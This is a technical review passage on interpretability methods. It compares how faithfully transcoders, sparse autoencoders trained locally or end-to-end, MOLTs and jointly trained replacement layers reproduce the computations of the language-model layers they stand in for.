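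The transcoder reached a normalized error of 0.01 without copying the MLP. For each neuron, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the feature with the most similar output direction. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder had found a good part of the true structure. An SAE with the same settings scored only 0.465. The researchers conclude that a transcoder can't rely on convenient but unfaithful features as an SAE can, because it has to reproduce the layer's behavior. Their results support only the weaker claim that the transcoder was more faithful than the SAE, since even with 1% error it got many of the directions substantially wrong. It's also unclear from the average whether most neurons had a mediocre match or some had an excellent one and others none.

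### How well transcoders match real MLPs

Ordinary networks have no known list of correct features, but transcoders can still be compared with a network's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the MLP itself sparse by keeping only the few dozen neurons with the largest activations at each token. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features and trained a linear map to correct the output. The network's predictions stayed closer to the original's, measured by KL divergence, with these sparse MLPs than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering to the network's behavior.

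The comparison of predictions isn't quite even, though, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence. That should give the pruned neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

Their comparison of Jacobians avoids this problem, because it uses the pruned neurons without any learned correction. They measure alignment as the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

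$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F \, \|B\|_F}$$

A score of 1 means that the two Jacobians are the same up to scale. For the two small matrices in Olah's example, the score is 0.58. For a Gemma 3 4B transcoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, it was about 0.3.

This score is very low, but a transcoder this sparse could not have scored 1. Each active feature in a transcoder responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. With 47 active features, the transcoder can respond to changes in at most 47 of the 2,560 input directions, while the MLP can respond to changes in many more. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore calculated the best possible score for a Jacobian with so few directions. The pruned neurons got most of the way to this maximum. All six Gemma Scope transcoders that the researchers tested, on models with 4 to 27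 billion parameters, scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the pruned neurons in the late layers. The neurons were equally sparse, so sparsity alone can't explain the transcoders' lower scores.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at which features produced the alignment. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these made up 9% of the transcoder's features but 64% of all feature activations. The neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while the non-neuron features together reached about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the other transcoders, where non-neuron features scored around 0.1 in all but the last few layers.

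Neuron features predictably align well, because each one nearly copies a term in the sum that makes up the MLP's Jacobian. The low score of the other features is more informative. Superposition could explain some of it, but a feature that correctly captured a concept spread over ten neurons should match the strong component that Olah expects to find, which would raise the score. There is little sign of this in the data.

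Many of the other features are nevertheless easy to interpret. The researchers tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and picked the transcoder feature that best detected each one. In 76% of cases, the text that activated this feature most strongly contained the pair. The figure for single neurons was zero. But a feature for "social security" may well be a useful label for the text without being a step in the MLP's computation.

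The claim that only neuron features reflect something stable in the network depends on how the transcoder was trained. With one training method, most features that reappeared in a second run from a different random start were neuron features. With another, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, about 67,000 features reappeared, but there were only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other features that reappeared.

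One of their case studies also suggests that features without a close neuron match can matter. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the MLP's output, and subtracted their contributions while the network did sums. Removing the 63 features that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The researchers regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, but that wouldn't explain the further drop of 45 points. The 24 seem to carry part of the answer that the network needs only when the 63 are gone.

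These alignment scores all measure responses to tiny changes in the input. Switching a feature off is a large change, so a transcoder whose Jacobian scores well could still respond to it wrongly.

### Changing the form of the stand-in

Some unfaithfulness may come from limits on what a transcoder feature can express. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of addition. Their transcoders had learned "lookup table" features for single facts, such as that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Covering every pair of final digits this way takes up to 100 features. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can add many different pairs. The lookup table gives the right answers but misses this structure. A lookup feature is like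 Olah's datapoint feature, but covers a narrow class of inputs instead of a single point.

Lindsey and colleagues replace the features with whole transformations, and call the result a MOLT:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The factor $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, and a penalty keeps most transforms inactive. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_t V_t$, so its output direction depends on the input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. The training target is the real output of one MLP, as with a per-layer transcoder.

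They measured faithfulness with the cosine similarity between Jacobians, averaged over many inputs, which Shabalin and Piotrowski later adopted. On Anthropic's 18-layer model, MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same L0. The transcoders' scores also got worse as the transcoders grew, while the MOLTs' scores were more stable.

MOLTs score higher partly because L0 counts active parts, not the directions each part can respond to. In the MOLTs that worked best on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one transform could respond to between 32 and 512 directions, so a MOLT and a transcoder with the same number of active parts aren't equally simple. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the better match to this extra freedom. But it can't explain why transcoders become less faithful as they get larger, because at a given L0 a large transcoder can respond to as many directions as a small one. A more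 likely reason is that larger transcoders have room for more narrow, lookup-like features, although nobody has tested this directly. Larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error, so anyone who judged them by error alone would have thought they were becoming more faithful.

MOLTs also make analysis harder. Since a transform has no fixed output direction, researchers need SAEs before and after the layer to describe what it does, and some transforms in the resulting graphs had no clear role. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed a smaller change, the skip transcoder, which adds one linear map from the MLP's input to its output. It reduced reconstruction error without making the features less interpretable. Its Jacobian can cover every direction, but the part added by the linear map is the same for all inputs, so that part can't capture how the MLP's response changes from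 one input to the next.

### A separate target for every layer

Despite these faults, a transcoder trained on one layer has its own target from the original network, so it can't learn to compensate for other transcoders, and its shortcuts stay within one MLP. Olah's datapoint feature computes its output in the wrong way, but it still passes the right values to the next layer on the inputs it was trained on. It can't skip that layer the way the CLT in the Boolean network did.

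Transcoders trained one layer at a time aren't trained to work together. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports that replacing all the MLPs in a language model adapted to cell biology raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, though *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a drop in accuracy of only 1.4 percentage points for the image model CLIP. A local loss also can't single out the errors that later layers are most sensitive to, because it doesn't take those layers into account.

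## End-to-end sparse autoencoders and the route to the output

A loss on the network's final prediction most heavily penalizes the errors that change the output most. But it doesn't require the stand-in to reproduce the activation it replaces, or the later layers to work as they normally do. Braun and colleagues studied both effects with one SAE at a time in a frozen network. Their results are easier to interpret than those for several stand-ins, because the SAE couldn't learn to correct the errors of others.

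### Why reconstruction error can be the wrong target

A local SAE minimizes squared distance, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose an activation has one component that is usually around 10 in size and has no effect on the output, and another that is around 1 and determines the next word. Leaving out the first adds about 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds about 1. If the SAE can use only a few features at a time, it gets a lower error by representing the first component, even though only the second affects the output.

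Braun and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small. It is the direction along which the activations just before layer 10 (counting from 0) vary most. When they replaced the component along it with the value from another text, at every token except the first, the predictions barely changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 high-variance directions they tested. The local SAE still reproduced this component faithfully. They also mapped the features of the local SAE together with those of an SAE trained on the output. The region of features pointing away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and only 2 from the other.

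"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" suggests that local SAEs in general may describe the dataset more than the network's computation. As a dictionary grows, its features tend to split into narrower ones, and in the extreme case every data point could have its own feature. Such an SAE would reconstruct its data perfectly without explaining anything about the network. In one group of features at layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the features trained on the output responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

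Similarly, when Shabalin and Piotrowski added terms to their correction for pruned MLPs, the reconstruction error fell but the KL divergence did not.

One objection is that Braun and colleagues train on the same quantity they then use as a score. They raise this themselves, citing Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They answer that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly.

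This is a fair answer if the aim is to account for performance, but training on the output makes the spliced-in loss less useful as evidence of faithfulness. A low loss for a local SAE is some evidence, though weak, that its features capture what the network uses, because the SAE wasn't trained to reduce that loss. If the SAE was trained on the output, a low loss mainly shows that the training worked, and evidence that it is faithful has to come from elsewhere.

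### Three losses on the same network

Braun and colleagues compared three ways to train an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|a^{(l)} - \hat{a}^{(l)}\|^2 + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+downstream}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

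Here $a^{(l)}$ is the real activation, $\hat{a}^{(l)}$ is the SAE's output, and $\phi\,\|f\|_1$ is the sparsity penalty, a constant times the sum of the feature activations. In the end-to-end loss, $y$ is the network's original prediction and $\hat{y}$ is its prediction with the SAE in place. This loss has no reconstruction term. The last loss adds the squared error at every later layer $k$, weighted by $\beta$, but still has no reconstruction term at layer $l$.

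They trained SAEs with each training loss on 400,000 passages of web text. For a closer comparison, they picked three at layer 6 that gave the network similar losses when spliced in. Without an SAE, the network's loss on this kind of text is 3.139.

| SAE at layer 6 | Rise in loss | L0 | Features in use | Length of output relative to real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.92 |
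| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.56 |

A rise of 0.145 means the hybrid typically gives the correct token about 13% less probability than the network did. To keep the rise that small, the local SAE needs 69 active features per token, while the end-to-end SAE needs fewer than 28. At equal L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. Increasing the local SAE from 46,080 to 76,800 features, or doubling its training data, did not noticeably improve it. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

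The features trained with the downstream term were also at least as easy to interpret as the local ones. To score each feature, one language model wrote an explanation of it and another tried to predict the feature's activations from that explanation. The scores showed no difference between SAEs with similar L0. But they only depend on when a feature is active, so an SAE could score well even if its output took an unusual path through the rest of the network.

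### Same prediction, different path

Later activations show whether the path has changed. The pure end-to-end SAE had a much worse reconstruction error than the local SAE at every later layer. These layers are unchanged, so a different path means they are working on activations they don't normally receive. For example, Braun and colleagues suggest that a feature could rely on a transformation in a later layer that the network doesn't use, or uses for another purpose.

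Part of the mismatch is simply a difference in length. As the last column of the table shows, the end-to-end SAE's output was on average less than a third as long as the real activation (leaving out the first token, where activations are unusually large). GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block reads it, so a vector that points the right way but is too short gives the next block the same input. The output loss therefore does little to correct the length.

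The change in length still matters. If the SAE shrinks an activation from length 100 to 31, a vector of length 10 added by a later layer counts for about three times as much relative to the activation. When Braun and colleagues rescaled all the activations to the same length, the match improved greatly for the end-to-end SAEs. The overall pattern of differences between the three methods stayed the same, however, so scale explains only part of the mismatch.

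Local SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar features, as did SAEs trained with the downstream term. Pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features from each seed, although their L0 and spliced-in loss hardly varied. Apparently many sets of features can produce the right output, and the output loss doesn't determine which set an SAE learns. If two sets are very different, at most one can be the set the network itself uses. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that an SAE has found the network's features, since two local SAEs could agree because both describe the same dataset.

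### What the downstream term repairs

Adding the downstream term made the SAE's errors at later layers almost the same as the local SAE's. This SAE needed more active features than the pure end-to-end SAE, but about half as many as the local one. This is the best result in the experiment because it keeps most of the gain in sparsity while bringing later activations back near their usual values.

The biggest gap in this protection is at the SAE's own layer, where the output was still only 56% of the normal length. Braun and colleagues left this layer out so that the SAE could drop directions that don't matter to the network. But an error there can also disappear because the next layer compensates for it. Suppose one component of the residual stream is 10 before layer 6, and layer 6 adds 2, for a total of 12. If the SAE outputs 6 and the layer happens to add 6, the total is still 12. The downstream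 error is zero, even though layer 6 added 6 instead of the 2 it adds in the original network.

At layer 10, only one later layer can be compared, and the SAE with the downstream term matched it about as well as the local SAE did. At its own layer, however, its output was about a third of the normal length and matched the activation's direction less well than the pure end-to-end SAE's output did. So an SAE can match later layers well while reconstructing its own layer poorly.

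Many of the features this SAE learned closely resembled the local SAE's, but a separate group pointed in very different directions. It's unclear whether these are important features that the local SAE missed or directions that happen to produce the right result in later layers. Matching activations on ordinary text isn't enough to determine which.

### Evidence from stitched networks

Research on model stitching offers a test in which the correct answer is known. Researchers cut two trained networks in half, connect the first half of one to the second half of the other through a small map, and train only the map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to do this. "Task loss matching" trains the map on the final output, while "direct matching" trains it to produce activations similar to those the second half normally receives. Training an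 end-to-end SAE is like task loss matching, and training a local SAE is like direct matching, except that an SAE has to pass everything through a few active features.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) stitched image classifiers to themselves. When both halves come from the same network, cut at the same layer, the ideal map between them changes nothing. They started from that map and trained it on the classification task. They also stitched each layer to all the others to check whether it worked best with itself. With task loss matching, only 64% of layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer worked best with themselves, compared with all layers in both networks with direct matching.

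The reason seems to be that task loss matching produces unnatural activations. Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognize activations the layer doesn't normally produce. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the stitched activations from the real ones, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started out perfect and training moved it away. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image models.

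These findings suggest that the changed path in GPT-2 reflects a general risk of training on the output, but the comparison has limits. The task loss in these self-stitching experiments used the correct labels, while Braun and colleagues used the network's own predictions. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* tried both kinds of target and found highly correlated results. The number of outputs may matter more, since these classifiers chose among ten classes, while GPT-2 gives probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. Matching all of those probabilities is a stricter requirement, so an SAE should have fewer ways to do this with strange activations.

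Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tested a loss similar to the downstream term. It compares activations at the stitch and at every later layer up to the second-to-last, including the layer that Braun and colleagues left out. The researchers added small colored pixel patterns to the training images, and each pattern's color indicated the class. The stitching map learned to use these patterns even though neither network had seen them before. When the researchers shuffled the patterns between classes, the stitched network agreed less with the second network's predictions. The same happened with direct matching and task loss matching.

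An SAE could make a similar mistake. The residual stream contains information that later layers ignore but that correlates with what they compute. If an SAE is too sparse to represent every input the network uses, it may replace several accurate features with one that detects a correlated cue and writes the expected result, because this takes fewer active features. Later activations would then match the original network's on ordinary text, but for the wrong reason, and would stop matching when the correlation broke. Local SAEs can also make this mistake.

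Athanasiadis and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training the map on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones. Stitching then works only if the second network also treats each artificial image like its real counterpart. This method doesn't work for an SAE, because the layers before and after the SAE belong to the same network. If two inputs produce the same activation at the SAE's layer, the later layers will always treat them alike.

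### A short finetune after local training

Later work has mostly tried to get the benefits of the output loss with less compute. Reconstruction remains the usual training target, including for the standard transcoders in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. Reconstruction is a local loss, so researchers can run the network once, stop at the layer they need, and train many SAEs on the stored activations. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that training six SAEs end-to-end at a middle layer could multiply the compute used to run the network by up to 48.

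Karvonen's alternative is to train locally and add the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, usually a few percent of the total. The loss in this last stage is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\text{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ changes with each batch to keep the two terms equal in size. This short finetune removed 20% to 50% of the rise in spliced-in loss. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20.

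Unlike either end-to-end loss in the GPT-2 experiment, this loss includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. When Karvonen finetuned on the KL divergence alone, the spliced-in loss was virtually the same, but the reconstruction was significantly worse. So in this experiment, including the reconstruction term kept the activation closer to the original with almost no loss in output quality.

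The finetuning results also weaken the argument that local SAEs learn the wrong features. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which can shift its 65,000 features only along the same two directions. A correction that small can't replace a dictionary of dataset features with one of functional features. Small adapters placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the improvement, and combining them with the finetune added very little. Much of local SAEs' higher loss therefore seems to come from a simple error that any of these methods can fix. The poor result with 20 active features suggests that the choice of features matters more when the SAE must be very sparse.

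Full end-to-end training did seem to produce different features. Karvonen tested the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of practical tasks such as changing which country a network associates with a city without changing the associated language. SAEs trained with both loss terms throughout scored notably lower on several of these tasks than locally trained SAEs, even though their spliced-in losses were similar to those of the finetuned SAEs. Finetuning improved scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

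The low scores may be due to the training data, because the output loss requires whole passages in order, while local training can shuffle activations from many texts. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference to the finetuned SAEs, which is some evidence against this explanation. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features might be more faithful to the network but harder to separate into human concepts. The instability across seeds in GPT-2 makes that hard to believe for SAEs trained on the output alone, but Karvonen's SAEs also had a reconstruction term, which may have made them more stable.

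*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the finetune can improve transcoders when they replace the MLP in the network. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which chooses a layer for each token, used a more restricted version in an experiment on Llama 3.2 1B. It kept the reconstruction loss, gave the KL term a weight of 0.1, and trained only the decoder. With the encoder frozen, finetuning can't make a feature respond to new inputs, but it can still change what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

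*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also tests whether the features matter to the output, by setting the most active ones to zero and measuring how much further the prediction moves from the original. This would expose features that merely describe the data, but not a feature that reaches the right output by an unusual path, because removing that feature would change the prediction too.

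### Adapting the network to the SAE

The spliced-in loss can also fall without any change to the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze a finished SAE and adjusted the network around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$h(x) = W_0 x + ABx$$

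Training changes only $A$ and $B$, with the original network's prediction as the target. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss for a range of SAEs on Gemma 2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, this method reached the same loss as end-to-end SAEs in between a twentieth and a third of the time. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted network reached its output by a different path, as the pure end-to-end SAE had in GPT-2. After the adaptation, its activations downstream of the SAE were slightly closer to the original network's than before, and the researchers conclude that the computation also follows the original more closely. The activations alone don't justify that conclusion, because the layers that produce them now have different weights. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE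 gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all later layers, as one would expect if that layer had learned to compensate for the SAE's errors before they spread.

The method helps most when several SAEs are in the network at once. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. With three, it fell from 3.55 to 2.45, which was better than a single SAE without adaptation. Chen and colleagues think this could help trace circuits by reducing the need for error terms. But the circuits would belong to the adapted network, and some of their steps might exist only to correct the SAEs. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may be unacceptable for some purposes, and they haven't shown that their method finds more faithful circuits.

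## Replacement layers that correct each other's errors

When Chen and colleagues put seven SAEs into one network, they adapted the network's own weights to limit the damage. Replacement layers that train together can limit it themselves by correcting each other's errors. Part of what their features compute then only corrects other features, so the replacement has begun to model its own artifacts. Whether training encourages this depends on what input each layer receives and what its output has to match.

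### A two-layer example

Take a network whose residual stream is a single number $x$, with two MLPs and no attention. The first MLP adds twice what it reads, and the second adds half of what it reads:

$$h_1 = x + 2x = 3x, \qquad h_2 = h_1 + 0.5\,h_1 = 4.5x$$

Now replace both MLPs. Suppose the sparsity penalty holds the early stand-in at $1.8x$ instead of $2x$. Shrinkage like this is realistic, as the SAEs in GPT-2 small showed. The late stand-in therefore reads $2.8x$, and it multiplies this by a coefficient $c$ that training has to find. If the target is the network's final output, the best coefficient satisfies

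$$2.8x\,(1 + c) = 4.5x, \qquad c = 0.607$$

The hybrid's output is now exactly right. But with the late stand-in alone in the real network, its input is $3x$ and the output becomes $4.82x$, which is 7.1% too high. A faithful late stand-in, with a coefficient of 0.5, makes no error alone, but together with the early stand-in it gives $4.2x$, which is 6.7% too low. A researcher who compared the two late stand-ins by the loss of the full replacement would choose the unfaithful one.

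Giving the late stand-in clean inputs doesn't stop it from compensating, because the loss is computed after the early error has entered the stream. The stand-in then reads the original $3x$, but its output is added to a stream that holds only $2.8x$. To reach $4.5x$ it has to add $1.7x$, so its coefficient becomes 0.567.

Changing the target to the real MLP's output, $1.5x$, doesn't solve the problem either if the late stand-in reads the distorted stream, because the stand-in then needs a coefficient of 0.536 to produce $1.5x$ from $2.8x$. The table shows how each version does under the three ways of splicing.

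| Late stand-in reads | Its target | Coefficient | Both replaced, late one reads $2.8x$ | Both replaced, late one reads $3x$ | Late one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8x$ | Final output | 0.607 | Exact | 2.7% too high | 7.1% too high |
| $3x$ | Final output | 0.567 | 2.5% too low | Exact | 4.4% too high |
| $2.8x$ | Real MLP's output | 0.536 | 4.4% too low | 2.1% too low | 2.4% too high |
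| $3x$ | Real MLP's output | 0.5 | 6.7% too low | 4.4% too low | Exact |

Only the version in the last row copies the MLP, and it does worst when both layers are replaced. Ameisen and colleagues also train their CLTs to copy the MLPs, so their full replacement model may disagree with the original partly because its layers aren't trained to correct each other's errors. A replacement trained to match the original model's output could well score higher and be less faithful.

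Compensation is easier to see in a local replacement model than in the loss. With the coefficient of 0.607, the late stand-in would write $1.82x$ where the MLP writes $1.5x$, so its error node would have to subtract $0.32x$, while the faithful stand-in would need no error node.

### What the best late stand-in computes

The same reasoning works for vectors and for MLPs of any shape. Let $\varepsilon$ be the early stand-in's error term, meaning the real output minus the stand-in's, so that the stream after it is $h_1 - \varepsilon$. Let $m$ be the second MLP and $s$ the output of its stand-in. The hybrid's final stream matches the original's when

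$$h_1 - \varepsilon + s = h_1 + m(h_1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = m(h_1) + \varepsilon$$

The best late replacement layer outputs what the real MLP would have output, plus whatever the early replacement layer left out, $\varepsilon$. If the early layer wrote too much, $\varepsilon$ is negative and the late layer subtracts the excess. A local replacement model makes the same correction with an error constant, which is visible as a separate node. With joint training, the correction is mixed into features that researchers will try to interpret as the second layer's work.

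When the late stand-in reads the distorted stream $z = h_1 - \varepsilon$, its departure from the real MLP has two parts:

$$s - m(z) = \big[\,m(h_1) - m(z)\,\big] + \varepsilon$$

The bracket corrects for the wrong input by adding the difference between the MLP's output on the right stream and its output on the wrong one. The last term fills the gap in the stream itself. In the example, the late stand-in adds $1.7x$ where the real MLP would have added $1.4x$. Of the extra $0.3x$, $0.1x$ corrects for the input and $0.2x$ fills the gap. Only the $0.2x$ remains if the inputs are clean, and only the $0.1x$ remains if the target is the real MLP's output.

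If the early stand-in is trained too, instead of staying fixed as it has so far, a correct output no longer determines how much each layer contributes. In the clean-input version, suppose the early stand-in adds $ax$ and the late one adds $b \cdot 3x$. The output is right whenever $a + 3b = 3.5$. The network's own solution is $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, but $a = 0$ and $b = 1.17$ works just as well, and a sparsity penalty favors it because the early stand-in is switched off. With more layers, and still leaving attention aside, the final error is the sum of all the stand-ins' errors. A loss on the output keeps that sum small but lets the individual errors be large.

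In practice, a replacement layer can correct an earlier layer's error only as far as it can predict that error from its own input. With a squared loss, the best it can do is add back the average error for inputs like the one it receives. Engels and colleagues showed that SAE errors are partly predictable from the activation, so later layers may have something to learn. The predictable share fell as the SAEs grew wider or used more active features, so better replacement layers may leave less for later ones to correct. This evidence is indirect because a late transcoder reads a different activation from the one the early transcoder got wrong, and has only a few features to work with.

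Clean inputs make prediction easier in one respect, because the residual stream that a late replacement layer reads contains the real outputs of all the earlier MLPs. The layer can copy what the early replacement layers missed from its input to its output instead of inferring it.

### Compensation on purpose

Engineers who compress language models use the same effect deliberately. Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits, usually one layer at a time, and the rounding errors of early layers distort the inputs to later ones. *CoreQ* (2026) describes two possible targets for each layer. The standard target is what the original layer would output given the distorted activations. In the two-layer example, the distorted input is $2.8x$ and the target is $1.4x$, so the coefficient stays at 0.5. The newer target is what the original layer outputs given the original activations, which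 changes the coefficient to 0.536.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, gives the general formula for the corrected weights before rounding:

$$W^* = W + \alpha\, W (X - \hat{X})\, \hat{X}^{\top} \big(\hat{X}\hat{X}^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

$X$ holds the original inputs to the layer, $\hat{X}$ holds the distorted ones, and $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the correction. With $W = 0.5$, $X = 3x$, $\hat{X} = 2.8x$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 / 2.8 = 0.536$.

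Guo quantized two language models with 8 billion parameters to 4 bits, and a half-strength correction beat plain rounding for both models on every text and every sample of fitting data. So a simple linear correction can recover part of the inherited error even in networks far larger than a toy example. This is useful for making a network smaller, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what each layer does, because the correction adds something that the original layer didn't have.

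The corrections also depend on the text used to fit them. Guo checked them separately on each of the 48 weight matrices in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The correction increased the error of none of the matrices on the text used for fitting, but it increased the error of 11 or 12 on other text. Guo also quotes results for Llama-2-7B at 3 bits from the developers of one of these methods. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 10.9 without correction, 7.9 at half strength and 8.2 at full strength. The developers attributed the worse result at full strength to overfitting. A stand-in that compensates may have a similar weakness, because its correction fits the mistakes that other stand-ins usually make, and they may make different ones on unusual text.

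Errors can also cancel by luck. In one of Guo's examples, two layers each multiply by 1, but rounding changes the first to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the output is nearly right at 0.99. Fully correcting the second layer for the first layer's error removes this cancellation and gives 0.89. But in the two small models where Guo measured it, the overlap between inherited and new errors was tiny, never close to the level at which the correction would do harm. These are rounding errors, and the errors of sparse models might behave differently. Still, if several replacement layers score much better together than their individual errors would suggest, luck is unlikely to be the reason.

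### One set of transcoders, three tests

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for compensation in a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLPs with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders that averaged 8, 16 or 32 active features per token at each layer. The training loss was the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the original's. They trained some transcoders in the error-propagating setting, others in the clean-input setting, and a further group of per-layer transcoders one at a time, with the rest of the network unchanged.

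The researchers then tested every transcoder under all three protocols. The choice of protocol should make little difference to a faithful transcoder. The table shows how much the network's loss rose above 2.71, its value before any replacement.

| How the transcoders trained | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
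| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |

A rise of 0.18 means that the hybrid typically gives the correct token 16% less probability than the network did. A rise of 2.9 cuts that probability by a factor of 18, and 3.5 cuts it by a factor of 33. Only the transcoders' inputs have changed, not their weights. CLTs followed the same pattern as per-layer transcoders.

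The last row covers transcoders trained separately, which had no opportunity to compensate for each other's errors. Four times the average rise for a single layer would be 0.52 to 0.76, and the actual rise with all four in place was 0.56 to 0.99. The errors of separately trained transcoders therefore roughly add up, with some extra damage from compounding. Joint training reduced the total rise to 0.32 or 0.18. Karvonen showed that the output loss can improve even a single SAE, but that loss can't explain the gain here because the separately trained transcoders had it too.

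The 0.18 for clean inputs is remarkably low, since replacing all four MLPs degraded the network about as much as replacing one of them with a separately trained transcoder. But a clean-input hybrid needs the original network running alongside it to supply the activations. Its last transcoder reads a stream that already includes the contributions of three real MLPs, and if it passes some of their work on to the output, the 0.18 partly reflects computation that the original network did.

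Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained in the error-propagating setting learns both what its MLP does and the systematic errors of the transcoders before it.

### Learned compensation or unfamiliar inputs

A large gap between the protocols doesn't by itself prove that the layers learned to correct each other's errors. Changing the protocol gives a transcoder different inputs from those it was trained on, and it might fail simply because they are unfamiliar. Such failures can be abrupt, like the one Lee and Heimersheim saw when they stretched the errors of end-to-end SAEs. A jump in loss from 0.18 to 2.9 could therefore come from a fairly modest change in the activations.

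The first layer's transcoder can't cause the gap, because nothing comes before it and it receives the same input under every protocol. The extra loss must start in the other three layers.

The separately trained transcoders are a useful control for those layers. They were also trained only on real activations, so inputs containing other transcoders' errors were as unfamiliar to them as to the clean-input group. With all four in place, they raised the loss by at most 0.99, while the clean-input group raised it by at least 2.9 when errors could propagate. If unfamiliar inputs were the whole explanation, the two groups should have raised the loss by similar amounts.

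The loss may well have risen so much because the two groups faced different errors. Clean-input training keeps only the combined error small, so each transcoder in that group may make a large error that the others cancel. Once the transcoders read each other's outputs, these large errors reach the next layer, whose input is then much more unusual than any in the control group. But this wouldn't make the individual transcoders any more faithful, because they would already have been relying on each other to cancel their errors, which is the problem raised in the compensation argument.

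The unfamiliar-input explanation is stronger for transcoders trained in the error-propagating setting. Except for the one in the first layer, they may never have received a normal activation. Nothing in their loss keeps the stream between layers close to its usual values, and the pure end-to-end SAE in GPT-2 showed how far activations can drift under such a loss. A late transcoder that has adapted to a distorted stream could fail on clean inputs even if it corrects no errors. In both cases the transcoder gives wrong outputs on the activations the network actually produces, so the distinction matters little to someone who wants to know how the network works.
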